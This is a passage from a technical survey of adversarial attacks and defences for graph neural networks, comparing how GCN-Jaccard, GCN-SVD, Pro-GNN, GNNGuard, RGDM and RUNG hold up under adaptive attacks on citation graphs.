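Bias can also affect nodes with few links, which GCNs tend to classify less accurately even without an attack. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in defended networks after Metattack had added 25% more links.

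The table gives accuracy in percent for all test papers and for those with at most five links, with differences in percentage points. GCN-Jaccard deletes links between dissimilar papers, SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation, and De2GNN is the study's own remedy.

| Graph | Network | Difference without attack | All papers, attacked | At most five links, attacked | Difference, attacked |
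|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.22 | 45.70 | 43.96 | 1.74 |
| Cora | GCN-Jaccard | 0.29 | 72.31 | 71.35 | 0.96 |
| Cora | SVD | −0.05 | 64.47 | 64.08 | 0.39 |
| Cora | De2GNN | 0.01 | 75.38 | 74.91 | 0.47 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 1.15 | 49.92 | 47.77 | 2.15 |
| Citeseer | GCN-Jaccard | 1.19 | 70.24 | 69.29 | 0.95 |
| Citeseer | SVD | 1.59 | 62.71 | 60.24 | 2.47 |
| Citeseer | De2GNN | 1.14 | 71.71 | 70.82 | 0.89 |

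These differences look small partly because most papers have few links, so the two columns mostly cover the same papers. Dividing each difference by the share of papers with more than five links gives the gap between papers with many links and papers with few. If that share were 20%, the gaps on the attacked Cora graph would be about 8.7 points for the GCN, 4.8 for GCN-Jaccard and 2.4 for De2GNN.

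De2GNN tries to give these papers better neighbours:

1. It deletes links between papers with dissimilar features.
2. It trains a surrogate on the cleaned graph. If the surrogate is confident about a paper with few links, De2GNN links that paper to others that the surrogate confidently puts in the same class.
3. It builds a second graph that links each paper to those with the most similar features, whatever the original links were.
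4. It trains a GCN on each graph and learns how much weight each paper should give to the two results.

Deleting links mattered most. Accuracy on Cora papers with few links fell from 74.9% to 62.7% without that step, to 71.8% without the added links, and to 74.8% without the second graph.

De2GNN was the most accurate network on every attacked graph, but it didn't consistently make accuracy more equal. On Citeseer, its accuracy gap was only 0.06 points smaller than GCN-Jaccard's. The bias also didn't appear on every graph. On PubMed, the attacked GCN was more accurate on papers with few links (57.9%) than on all papers (56.5%).

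The attack was also not adapted to De2GNN. An attacker who knew about De2GNN could add links between similar papers on different topics, and the first step would keep them. If these links caused errors in the surrogate's predictions, De2GNN would add more wrong links.

### When confidence stops matching accuracy

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of its predictions with 0.9 confidence are correct. Many systems act on confidence as well as on the predicted class. A bank might block a payment automatically if its fraud score is 0.99 but send it to an employee for review if the score is 0.60. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how an attacker could overload human reviewers or slip past them without changing any predicted class.

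The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. If a network is right about 90 of 100 papers and gives each prediction a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is 0. If an attack lowers every confidence to 0.6, the ECE rises to 0.3, but accuracy is still 90%.

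Dang and colleagues also define a class-wise version, which makes this comparison for each class's probability and averages over the classes. Its values can be much smaller. For example, the same drop gives about 0.09 if there are seven equally common classes and the lost confidence is spread evenly over the other six.

One evasion attack aims to reduce the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. It assumes that the attacker knows the network's gradients and can change only the target's own links. The attack pushes all the class probabilities towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because narrowing the gap between the two most probable classes can easily let the second overtake the first. It avoids edges that seem likely to flip the prediction, and if one does, it looks for a change that restores the original class. It also explores several altered graphs in parallel,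 so that one bad choice doesn't end the search.

In a test on 100 targets, the attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average and never changed the predicted class. Random changes to the target's links also never changed the class, and they lowered confidence by 0.24, about two-thirds as much as the attack.

The next table shows the ECE of GCNs with five calibration methods. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling adjust the class scores after training. CaGCN also uses the graph to adjust confidence, and DCGC changes the weights of the edges.

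| Method | Cora, clean | Cora, confidence lowered | Cora, confidence raised | PubMed, clean | PubMed, confidence lowered | PubMed, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 0.135 | 0.042 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.088 |
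| DCGC | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

Lowering confidence usually did more damage than raising it. The GCN is right most of the time, so its confidence can fall much further below its accuracy than rise above it.

Dang and colleagues also present a theorem that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This is true when the attacker lowers confidence. If every confidence falls to 1/K, the ordinary ECE is accuracy − 1/K, or about 0.71 for a network with 85% accuracy on seven classes. But their formula for raised confidence is wrong:

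ECE = [(K − 2) · accuracy + 1]/K.

A network that is always right and always fully confident is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE should be 0, but the formula gives (K − 1)/K. The proof counts papers correctly assigned to other classes instead of papers in the given class that the network misclassified. When every confidence is 1, the ordinary ECE is 1 − accuracy, so more accurate networks are less vulnerable to this attack.

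DCGC held up best, and Dang and colleagues recommend methods of this kind. Its ECE on Cora even fell under both attacks, but its confidence may still have changed, because lowering the confidence of an overconfident network can improve its calibration. Measuring how far an attacker can move DCGC's confidence would require comparing each node's confidence before and after the attack.

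## Removing suspicious edges, and attackers who know the filter

Attackers usually link papers that have little in common, so a defender knows roughly what to look for. Four well-known defences delete or weaken links that look out of place. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard compare the two papers each link connects, GCN-SVD uses the pattern of links across the whole graph, and Pro-GNN does both. These defences protect a GCN well against attacks designed for an undefended network, but much less well against attacks that take the defence into account.

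### Deleting links between dissimilar papers

GCN-Jaccard, the defence that Wu and colleagues proposed, cleans the graph once, before training. It deletes every link between two papers whose Jaccard similarity is zero, although an operator can set a higher threshold. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number of words that appear in either. Suppose the target paper uses the words "graph", "network", "node" and "training". The table compares it with three other papers.

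| Paper | Words | Shared words | Words in either paper | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | graph, network, attack | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| B | protein, enzyme, folding | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| C | protein, enzyme, folding, graph | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |

GCN-Jaccard would keep a link to A and delete a link to B. It would also keep a link to C, which is almost the same paper as B.

Wu and colleagues attacked 40 papers in each of two graphs and retrained the network afterwards. They used Nettack and three gradient attacks, including their own IG-JSMA. To estimate the effect of adding an edge, IG-JSMA averages the gradient over several fractional edge weights between 0 and 1, which is more reliable than a single gradient. The table shows the share of attacked papers that each network classified correctly. (Wu and colleagues call the first graph Cora ML, but its size matches Cora.)

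| Graph | Attack | GCN | GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| Cora | IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Citeseer | IG-JSMA | 2.5% | 80.0% |

The filter added less than eight seconds to training and changed accuracy on the clean graphs by no more than 0.2 points. The defence worked against all four attacks, so Wu and colleagues call it "attack-independent". But all four tend to target the same kind of edge, and none was designed to account for the filter.

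GCN-Jaccard also needs informative features. The blogs in PolBlogs have none, so researchers usually give each blog a unique feature. No two blogs then share a feature, so the filter would delete every link.

### Keeping only the main patterns of links

GCN-SVD doesn't need features to judge a link. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, who introduced it in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), used the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

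A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each singular value σ measures the strength of its pattern. The strongest patterns tend to reflect broad structure, such as groups of papers that cite each other. GCN-SVD keeps only the r strongest patterns and trains the GCN on their sum, which is a low-rank approximation of the graph.

Entezari and colleagues found that Nettack mainly affected the weak patterns. Nettack's usual budget for a target with d links is d + 2 changes. If these all involve the target, they form a pattern of their own with a singular value of √(d + 2). For a paper with seven links, that is √9 = 3. If the weakest pattern that GCN-SVD keeps has a singular value of 5, GCN-SVD should remove the attack along with the other weak patterns. By this reasoning, the defence would work for every target with fewer than 5² − 2 = 23 links. Fewer than 1% of papers in Citeseer have more than 20 links.

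The defence lowered Nettack's success rate on Citeseer from 98% to 36%. But the calculation compares only the strengths of the patterns, so it assumes that the false links form a separate pattern. False links that reinforce one of the patterns GCN-SVD keeps can survive even if there are few of them.

Entezari and colleagues considered an attacker who knew this. Their attack, LowBlow, alters Nettack's changes so that they affect the strong patterns, and it fooled the defended network. But it also visibly changed the distribution of link counts, and when they corrected this, the attack affected the weak patterns again. They concluded that such an attack would be noticeable. LowBlow was not a very realistic test, though, because it changes link weights by fractional amounts across the graph, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out. A real attacker has to add or remove whole links.

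### Learning a cleaner graph during training

*Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Pro-GNN, which learns a new adjacency matrix S at the same time as the network's weights θ. It starts from the attacked graph A′ and minimises

‖S − A′‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖∗ + λΩ(S) + γL_train(θ, S),

where α, β, λ and γ set the importance of each term:

- ‖S − A′‖² keeps the new graph close to the one the operator has.
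- ‖S‖₁, the sum of all link weights, favours a graph with few links.
- ‖S‖∗, the sum of the singular values, favours a graph with few patterns.
- Ω(S) penalises links between papers with different features. It adds up Sᵢⱼ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² over all pairs and halves the total.
- L_train is the GCN's usual training loss, which lets the known topics influence the choice of links.

Pro-GNN alternates between updating the GCN and the graph during training. To reduce the number of patterns, it subtracts a small amount from every singular value and sets negative results to zero. For example, if the amount is 0.5, values of 6, 3 and 0.4 become 5.5, 2.5 and 0. This works like a gradual version of GCN-SVD.

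These terms exploit the fact that Metattack quickly raises the rank of the adjacency matrix (the number of patterns needed to reproduce it exactly) and links papers with very different features. In the paper's experiments, deleting false links also lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones.

Pro-GNN did better than earlier defences in its original tests, even on heavily attacked graphs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RGDM* that when standard Metattack changed 25% of edges, Pro-GNN's accuracy was 69.7% on Cora and 69.0% on Citeseer, compared with 47.5% and 56.9% for an ordinary GCN. The attacker in these tests didn't know about Pro-GNN.

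### Reweighting links before every layer

The defences above all give the GCN a single cleaned graph to use in every layer. The one in *GNNGuard* (2020) checks the links again before each layer, using the representations that the network has calculated so far. The published code works as follows:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two representations at the ends of each link, and ignore the link in this layer if the similarity is below 0.1.
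2. For each paper, divide the remaining similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Add a link from each paper to itself, then apply the exponential function to all the weights.
4. Blend the new weights α with those from the previous layer.

The formula for the last step is

ωₖ = βωₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)αₖ,

where k is the layer and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. The first layer has no earlier weights to use, so β is 0 there. Blending prevents the graph from changing abruptly between layers, which could make training unstable.

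Like GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard relies on attackers linking dissimilar papers, and it does well against attackers who don't know about it. But step 3 makes the weights more equal. Suppose a paper has three genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.5 and a false one with a similarity of 0.1. After step 2, each genuine neighbour has a weight of 0.5/1.6 ≈ 0.31 and the false one has 0.06. The exponential turns these into 1.37 and 1.06. The false neighbour is one-fifth as similar as the others, yet its weight is 78% of theirs, before the GCN's usual adjustment for link counts. Much of the protection must therefore come from the cutoff at 0.1, and an attacker can look for papers just above it.

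### Designing an attack for each defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by strategy and tested seven of them. They chose the seven before running any experiments, generally taking the most cited defence with public code in each category.

| Strategy | Published defences | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD |
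| Learn a cleaner graph during training | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Train on simulated attacks | 10 | None |
| Change the training in other ways | 10 | GRAND |
| Reweight links by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Reweight links using probabilities | 6 | RGCN |
| Replace the average with a robust function | 4 | Soft Median |
| Other changes to the network | 3 | None |

The GRAND defence (not the attack of the same name) trains on copies of the graph with some papers' features randomly deleted. RGCN represents each paper by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance.

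An initial attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop. Nettack only has to skip the links that the filter would delete, so in the word-list example it would choose C instead of B. Gradient attacks on the defended network don't need this change. A link that the filter deletes has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and choosing it would not help the attack.

The first working attack on GCN-SVD took about three days. Small changes to the graph can make the gradients of the decomposition very unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with an approximation while planning the attack. They gave each paper i a score Pᵢᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well the strong patterns preserve a change to its links. A false link between papers i and j then gets the weight

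Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2.

For example, if two ordinary papers each have a score of 0.05, a link between them keeps about 5% of its strength. A link from one of them to a paper with a score of 0.95 keeps about 50%. A few papers dominate the strong patterns, and false links to well-connected papers were particularly effective. Against an undefended GCN, attackers prefer false neighbours with few links, so this defence reverses that preference.

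For GNNGuard, they kept the similarity cutoff from blocking the gradients of the links it would remove, because otherwise the attack couldn't tell which of those links were worth pursuing. They always tested the resulting changes on the complete defence.

The attack on Pro-GNN needed several adjustments. At first, the poisoned graphs worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by planning the attack on several networks with different seeds, choosing one network at random for each step. They also left out the sum of singular values when calculating gradients and started the search from a successful attack on an ordinary GCN.

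For poisoning attacks, they combined Metattack's gradient through training with PGD's fractional edges to create Meta-PGD, which, unlike Metattack, can reverse its earlier edge changes. For single targets, they also used a greedy search that tries every possible edge at the target or its neighbours, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. The search adapts automatically to any defence because it runs on the defended network.

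### Why a fixed filter fails

A filter looks effective against a transfer attack because the attack uses part of its budget on links that the filter removes. An adaptive attack can avoid those links, so the filter helps only if the links it keeps do much less damage than the ones it removes.

An attacker can choose from thousands of papers, so some harmful links will usually pass the filter. The defender can make the rule stricter, but this also removes genuine links. In Wu and colleagues' Nettack example, one of the target's genuine neighbours had a similarity of only 0.113. A threshold high enough to stop the link to paper C, which has a similarity of 0.14, would remove that genuine link too.

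Filters also can't restore edges that the attacker deleted. Deletions are usually a poor use of the attacker's budget against an undefended GCN, but they were disproportionately useful in the attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median.

Pro-GNN can restore links, and its decisions about individual links change during training. But its criteria stay the same, so an attacker can look for changes to the graph that satisfy them. One general way to do this is to include the defence's penalties in the attack's objective.

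### How much robustness was left

To give the defences a fair chance, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences' settings before the final tests to improve robustness without losing accuracy on the clean graph, and they did the same for the GCN. Their non-adaptive global attack was stronger than usual because, at each budget, they used whichever of several attacks did the most damage to an ordinary GCN.

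Even so, the adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average. This is a relative drop in the area under the accuracy curve across budgets, not a loss of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

GCN-SVD did worst. Changing 2% of the edges, about 100 links, reduced its accuracy on one graph to below 24%, which is worse than always guessing the most common topic. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this graph Cora ML, but its 2,485 papers and 5,069 links match the graph that the Pro-GNN paper calls Cora.

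Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN under global attack, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on the other graph. Networks with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so there was no sign of a trade-off between the two.

The main tests covered only two small citation networks, because most of the defences can't handle large graphs. The results also don't show that Entezari and colleagues were wrong about noticeable attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited only the number of changed edges, so a check on link counts might still detect an attack that adds many links to a few well-connected papers. They argue that such a check is just another weak defence, since Zügner and Günnemann found that it barely weakened Metattack, but that finding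 concerned a different attack on an undefended network.

### A reusable set of attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs so that other researchers could use them as a first test of a new defence. If any of these graphs eliminates the defence's advantage, that is enough to show the defence isn't robust in the worst case, without designing a new attack. Graphs from the attacks on Pro-GNN are especially useful because they were also highly effective against other networks.

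Passing the test proves much less. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried every global attack on every network, the attack designed for a particular network was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. They also note that GCN-SVD would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs designed to defeat it.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPROMPTSHIELD*, use part of the collection, which they count at 2,700 graphs. They study prompt tuning, in which an operator freezes a network already trained on another task and learns small additions to the node features. In one of their defences, an MLP learns from the few labelled papers without using any edges. Its most confident predictions then serve as extra labels for learning the additions, and an attacker who changes only edges can't affect these labels.

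Song and colleagues tested their defences on graphs designed to defeat GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard. With five labelled papers per topic and their better pretraining method, the MLP-based defence was 63% to 66% accurate across the eight tests. They call these attacks adaptive, but the attacker knew only the four older defences, so against the new defence they were transfer attacks. An attacker who knew about the new defence could look for edges that mislead the frozen network when it classifies the test papers, without attacking the MLP.

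### Adding generated papers to the graph

RGDM, short for Robust Graph Diffusion Model, leaves the suspicious links in the graph and adds new labelled nodes. Wang and colleagues designed it to work with an existing classifier, which then trains on the enlarged graph. It generates the new nodes in four steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses each paper's features and links into a short list of numbers. It learns to ignore unreliable links, and a penalty encourages the lists to follow a small number of patterns.
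2. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new lists of this kind for a chosen topic.
3. A decoder converts each new list into a paper with features and with links to existing papers.
4. The classifier trains on the original graph and the generated papers together.

RGDM therefore uses ideas from the earlier filters, but only to produce better training examples. It also dilutes the attack by adding links. On Citeseer, 785 added links lower the ratio of changed links to all links from 25% to 20.6%, although every false link remains.

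The filtering inside the generator affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues extended SG-GSR, a strong existing defence. Its accuracy on Cora was 77.8% after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. Adding papers from DoG, an earlier generator without these protections, lowered it to 75.6%. Ignoring unreliable links raised this to 76.6%, the penalty raised it to 77.4%, and a decoder that produces fewer links raised it to 79.1%.

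Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole method. This attacker could change links in the enlarged graph, including those of the generated papers, and could make the same number of changes as in the standard attack. In a second version, the attack's gradient also accounted for how RGDM selects reliable links. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Graph | Standard attack: SG-GSR | Standard attack: with RGDM | Adaptive: SG-GSR | Adaptive: with RGDM | Second version: SG-GSR | Second version: with RGDM |
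|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| PolBlogs | 87.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

RGDM's largest gain under adaptive attack was 3.9 percentage points, on Citeseer. In the second version, it was 3.2 points. The first version's gains were statistically significant on all four graphs, but Wang and colleagues don't report significance for the second.

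This is better evidence than a transfer attack would provide. Oddly, though, SG-GSR lost 3.2 more points on Citeseer under the first adaptive attack than under the standard attack, while RGDM lost only 1.9 more. An attack designed for RGDM should exploit RGDM's weaknesses, so a stronger one may exist.

The attack was also limited in ways that favoured RGDM. It changed the graph after RGDM had generated the new papers, whereas a real poisoning attacker could add false links beforehand and corrupt the generator's training. It still relied on Metattack's surrogate and did not calculate gradients through the whole diffusion process. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show that RGDM would withstand every adaptive attack. RGDM also raised SG-GSR's accuracy on clean graphs, by 0.2 to 2.6 points, so part of its benefit probably comes from more training examples rather than from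 resisting false links.

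## RUNG, a correction for the bias of robust averaging

Defences that change the average itself have withstood adaptive attacks better than those that filter links. Of the defences Hou and colleagues tested in attacks on single papers, only Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly outperformed an ordinary GCN. These three did about equally well, and all fell below the MLP as the budget grew. Hou and colleagues traced both results to a penalty that the three networks share, and replaced it to create RUNG, short for Robust Unbiased Aggregation.

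A high breakdown point does not prevent this kind of failure, since even a median can give the wrong answer before it breaks down. In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar objection to an earlier robust aggregation function. The analysis of that function showed that an attacker would struggle to push the output to infinity, but not that the output would stay nearly the same.

### Averaging as smoothing

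Aggregation makes linked nodes more alike, so we can describe it as a smoothing problem. The network looks for representations f that minimise

Σ ρ(yᵢⱼ) + λ Σ ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖², with yᵢⱼ = ‖fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ‖.

The first sum runs over all links and applies the penalty ρ to y, the difference between the representations of the two linked nodes after the usual adjustment for link counts. The second sum runs over all nodes and keeps each node's representation close to its starting value f⁽⁰⁾, with a strength set by λ.

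With λ = 0 and the squared penalty ρ(y) = y², one smoothing step is the GCN's weighted average without the learned weights and ReLU. A positive λ gives APPNP, which repeatedly mixes each node's starting representation back into the average.

The three more robust networks use the difference itself, ρ(y) = y, which is called an ℓ1 penalty. They look quite different because they minimise it in different ways:

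- Soft Median approximates the median of the neighbours, which is the value with the smallest total absolute difference from them. It uses a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the median.
- TWIRLS repeatedly recalculates the average and weights each link by 1/y, so that links between dissimilar nodes count for less.
- ElasticGNN can combine the ℓ1 penalty with the squared one and uses another algorithm to minimise the sum.

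The attacks give some support to this common explanation. Attacks on ℓ1 networks transferred best to other ℓ1 networks, although TWIRLS was an exception. The evidence for ElasticGNN is weaker, because Hou and colleagues couldn't work out how to attack it adaptively and used attacks planned on other networks instead.

### Why false links add up

The slope of the penalty shows how strongly a link pulls its two ends together. For the squared penalty the slope is 2y, so the most dissimilar neighbour pulls hardest. For the ℓ1 penalty the slope is always 1, so a very dissimilar false neighbour still pulls, but no harder than a similar one.

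The ℓ1 penalty has this effect in other uses too. It shrinks large values by the same amount as small ones, as Pro-GNN does with singular values, and statisticians call this systematic shrinkage estimation bias. In a graph, ℓ1 smoothing shrinks the differences across links, including false links, and the effects of several false links add up.

RUNG uses the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which statisticians developed to leave large values alone:

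ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and γ/2 otherwise.

The penalty's slope is 1 − y/γ up to y = γ and zero beyond that. For small differences the penalty is almost the same as ℓ1, and it approaches ℓ1 as γ goes to infinity. The table shows the pull of three links when γ = 2.

| Difference y | Squared | ℓ1 | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

A small example shows how the bias accumulates. Suppose a paper's own value is 0 and its four genuine neighbours have the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. An attacker adds false neighbours with the value 5. Ignoring link counts and the λ term, and starting the MCP calculation from the paper's own value, the results are:

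| False neighbours | Mean (squared penalty) | Median (ℓ1) | MCP, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 0 |

The false neighbours are still a minority in the last row, so the median has not broken down. But each one has moved the median by another 0.25, and a paper with a small margin could already be misclassified.

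Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with random points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8). As the share of outliers rose from 15% to 30% and then 45%, the ℓ1 estimate moved further from the true centre, while the MCP estimate stayed close to it.

### The layer update

RUNG first runs an MLP on each paper's words, and the output becomes the starting representation f⁽⁰⁾. It then applies ten aggregation layers that have no learned weights of their own. Each layer gives every link a weight based on the current difference between its ends,

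Wᵢⱼ = max(0, 1/(2yᵢⱼ) − 1/(2γ)),

and updates each node to

fᵢ′ = [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ fⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) + λfᵢ⁽⁰⁾] / [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ/dᵢ + λ].

Each link's weight is the slope of the penalty divided by 2y. The squared penalty would give every link a weight of 1, and ℓ1 would give 1/(2y). Under MCP the weight reaches zero at y = γ, so RUNG deletes the link for that layer.

Take a target whose starting and current value is 0, with three neighbours at 1, 3 and 6. If all four nodes have d = 4, the differences are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, as in the first table. With γ = 2, RUNG's weights are 0.75, 0.083 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the target's new value is

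(0.75 × 1 + 0.083 × 3 + 0 × 6)/4 ÷ (0.833/4 + 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

The same update would give 1.58 with the ℓ1 weights and 2.94 with the squared penalty. The neighbour at 6 contributes most of the squared-penalty result and nothing to RUNG's.

Like GNNGuard, RUNG recalculates the weights in every layer, but its weights follow from a single objective, and this allows Hou and colleagues to prove something about them. Their convergence theorem guarantees that the objective never rises from one layer to the next. Earlier reweighting algorithms needed a carefully chosen step size to ensure this, and a step that was too large could make them diverge. RUNG needs no step size, because the denominator of the update adjusts the step for each node. (The theorem as printed requires the link weight to be non-decreasing in y. The proof needs it to be non-increasing, which is true of RUNG.)

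The theorem doesn't guarantee that the layers find the solution with the lowest objective value, or that this solution is correct. With three false neighbours in the earlier example, the total MCP penalty is 5.375 at the true value of 0 and 5 at the attacker's value of 5. The false value is therefore the best solution by this measure, even though only three of the eight inputs are false neighbours. The calculation stays at 0 because it starts there, where the false neighbours have no weight.

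RUNG's starting point matters for the same reason. A graph-blind classifier computes it from the paper's words, which a structural attacker can't change, and the λ term keeps the paper near it. In the example, with this term added at λ = 0.1, the attacker needs six false neighbours rather than three to make the false solution the better one. RUNG's robustness therefore depends partly on that classifier.

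### Targeted attacks

Hou and colleagues tested RUNG with adaptive evasion attacks, using PGD directly on each defended network. They fixed each network's settings, then attacked 20 random papers in each of five data splits. The table shows percentage accuracy on the attacked papers in Cora ML. The budget is a share of the target's number of links.

| Network | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
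| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| TWIRLS with a cutoff | 82.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 |
| RUNG with ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The two RUNG rows give the most informative comparison because the networks differ only in the penalty. Changing the penalty hardly affects accuracy at small budgets, but raises it from 14.0% to 69.3% at a budget of 200%. The version of TWIRLS that cuts off links between very different nodes was also much more robust than the ordinary version, so the benefit of ignoring very different neighbours isn't limited to RUNG.

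The standard deviation across the five splits was often between 5 and 10 points, so small differences in the table are unreliable. RUNG's 3.3-point deficit against the MLP at 200% is smaller than this variation, but its 55-point lead over the ℓ1 version is much larger.

On Citeseer, the ℓ1 version was slightly more accurate than RUNG at budgets of 20% (75.3% compared with 70.7%) and 50% (73.3% compared with 69.3%). They were equally accurate at 100%, but RUNG was far more accurate at 200% (61.3% compared with 26.0%). The MLP's accuracy was 69.3%, so RUNG was no longer better than the MLP at a budget of 50% and was eight points worse at 200%.

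### Attacks on the whole graph

The global results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are accuracies on Cora ML, with the budget as a share of all edges:

| Network | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| RUNG with ℓ1 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 |
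| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |

At budgets of 5% and 10%, RUNG was only 0.2 or 0.3 points better than Soft Median. Its lead grew to 7.0 points at 40%, but at that budget it was no more accurate than the MLP. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG helps mainly at large budgets. On Citeseer, RUNG's accuracy fell to the MLP's level at a smaller budget, 20%, and was 2.4 points below it at 40%.

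The computation RUNG needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, so it also runs on the citation network of 169,000 papers. PR-BCD attacks that changed 10% of that network's edges reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 41.8% for a GCN, from 71.2% to 50.1% for Soft Median, and from 70.2% to 61.2% for RUNG. With 1% of edges changed, though, RUNG was no more accurate than its ℓ1 version.

When the networks trained on attacked graphs, RUNG was 64.6% accurate on Cora ML at an attack budget of 40%, and the GCN was 48.7% accurate. At a budget of 5%, RUNG was slightly less accurate than its ℓ1 version. Hou and colleagues report few details of this poisoning attack, so it's unclear whether the attacker anticipated the retraining, as Metattack does.

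RUNG works well partly because it keeps the MLP separate from the aggregation layers. Hou and colleagues also put MCP weights into an ordinary GCN, which transforms the representations between layers. This version was 56.5% accurate at a budget of 40%, about halfway between the GCN and RUNG. They found that the learned transformations scramble the differences between nodes, so a link that looks suspicious in the first layer may look normal in the second. In RUNG, the differences in successive layers were about four times as strongly correlated.

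However, the separation alone adds little robustness. APPNP also runs an MLP before aggregating, but its accuracy under the same attack was only 49.0%.

### How unbiased is RUNG?

Hou and colleagues measured bias as the total squared shift in the nodes' aggregated features. This bias grew with the attack budget in the ℓ1 networks but stayed close to zero in RUNG.

That seems hard to reconcile with the global results, in which RUNG's accuracy fell by 19.5 points. One possible explanation is that the measure squares each shift, so one paper that moves by 10 units adds as much to the total as 100 papers that each move by 1. An attack on RUNG could therefore flip many predictions through small shifts without producing a large total. Most predictions may still be unsafe, even though the low measured bias shows that RUNG prevents large distortions.

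Hou and colleagues compared the false links that attackers chose against different networks and found that attacks on RUNG did favour links between nodes with small differences. MCP offers little protection against such links, since a neighbour at y = 0.5 still has three-quarters of its ℓ1 pull when γ = 2. But the attacker needs papers that are similar to the target and lie on the other side of the class boundary. These are harder to find than papers with nothing in common with the target, and each one moves the target less.

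An attacker could also combine false links. A false neighbour at a distance of 3 has no effect when γ = 2. But if closer false neighbours first move the target 1.2 units towards it, the distance shrinks to 1.8 and the farther neighbour starts to pull the target too.

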